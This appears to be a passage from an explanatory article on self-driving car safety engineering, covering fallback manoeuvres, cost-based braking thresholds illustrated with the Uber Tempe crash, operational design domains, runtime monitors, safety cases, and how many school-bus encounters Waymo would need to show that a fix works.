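The fallback must also be safe. The NTSB report quotes Arizona's definition of a "minimal risk condition", a reasonably safe state that a driverless car should reach after a failure, such as a complete stop. Stopping before the floodwater in San Antonio would have been safe, but stopping in a fast lane may cause a crash, and stopping at a junction can block an ambulance. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions that Waymo cars shut down during a power outage in San Francisco. A car may therefore need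 several fallbacks, such as slowing, pulling over, taking another route or asking a remote worker for help, and enough time to carry out the selected one.

### When to brake

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable. Real emergencies are so rare that most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low, and hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

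The threshold for an alarm should depend on the cost of each error. Let $p$ be the probability that a hazard is real, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of failing to brake for a real one, and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of braking for nothing. If braking would prevent the collision, it is the better choice when

$$p>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary hard stop, the car should brake when the probability of hitting one exceeds about 0.1%. The car has to estimate that probability, and its estimate may be badly wrong for an unfamiliar object. The right threshold also changes with the situation, because a hard stop on an empty street is much less dangerous than one in front of a lorry.

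A milder response justifies a lower threshold. Suppose unnecessary gentle slowing is a hundredth as bad as an unnecessary hard stop, and gentle slowing prevents half of the expected harm. Slowing is then worthwhile at a probability of about 0.002%. In Tempe, the changing labels indicated doubt and could have triggered such a response. If the car had braked at 2 m/s² from 3.8 seconds before impact, when the label began to alternate, it would have reached the woman's path about a second later and at less than 25 mph. She might have been out of the way by then, and the software would have had more time to classify her.

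Waiting for confirmation can also be reasonable. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car could have checked the hazard for another second and still stopped in time if its braking had reached 7 m/s² immediately, though not under Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up. Uber's rule was flawed because it started the waiting period only after the software had judged that its permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. A better rule would check doubtful objects early and act on the available evidence before the deadline.

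### Operating limits

Developers can also keep a car out of situations it cannot handle. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as roads, speeds and weather. Uber's domain in Tempe covered mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph and most weather except heavy rain and snow. The software could be engaged only on those routes, but the operator had to judge the weather.

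A speed limit can follow from how far the car can see. If the sensors detect obstacles reliably within a distance $d$, and the system takes $L$ seconds to respond, a safe speed satisfies

$$vL+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le d.$$

Suppose fog reduces $d$ to 40 metres and the car can brake at 7 m/s². The highest safe speed is about 46 mph with a response time of half a second, and about 34 mph with 1.5 seconds. A more accurate detector that takes a second longer would therefore have to detect hazards from farther away to allow the same speed. Both speeds would be lower on a wet road, where braking is weaker.

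Operating limits make the service less useful. A robotaxi that avoids freeways takes longer on some trips, and one that stops running in heavy rain is unavailable when many people want a ride. Limits also work only if the system can detect when it is about to exceed them. A map can keep a car off freeways, but a construction zone may appear overnight on a road where the car is allowed to drive.

Hodge and colleagues explain why a monitor has to look both for conditions outside the approved domain and for gaps in what the model has learned within it. A Chinese traffic sign, for example, lies outside the domain of a car built for Europe. Other inputs lie inside the domain, but the model has not learned to handle them because the training data lacked examples or training failed to make use of them. The pedestrian in Tempe was a related case, since she was within the conditions Uber had approved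 but outside what its software could predict.

### What a monitor has to prove

Safety engineers usually present the evidence for a system in a safety case, a structured argument that supports each claim with documents and test results. Hodge and colleagues describe how developers derive requirements for each component from the hazards of the whole system. Independent testers then check the trained model on data its developers did not use for training. Besides a high score on a benchmark of unfamiliar images, the safety case for a monitor needs evidence that the alarm comes in time, even when the computer is at its slowest, and that the response makes the situation safer.

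In Tempe, one requirement might have been that the software detect any person approaching the car's lane at least 2.1 seconds before impact, the deadline under Uber's braking limits. A second could have capped the number of unnecessary hard stops per 1,000 miles. Testing the software against both would have shown whether it could meet the deadline without the false alarms that led Uber to delay braking.

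The safety case has to be maintained after deployment, because roads and software change. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring whether the system still meets its requirements and recording any violation that undermines the safety case. They also call for a plan for responding immediately to an alert, assessing its impact and correcting the cause. By this standard, the first school-bus violation after Waymo's update was evidence against the claim that the update had worked, regardless of the cars' overall crash rate.

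Waymo would need many encounters with stopped school buses to show that a later fix works. If a car has a probability $r$ of illegally passing the bus in each encounter, the probability of no violations in $n$ independent encounters is $(1-r)^n$. To be 95% confident that $r$ is below one in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation. Miles driven on streets without school buses would not count. The absence of citations since March is encouraging, but police do not see every violation, and the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.
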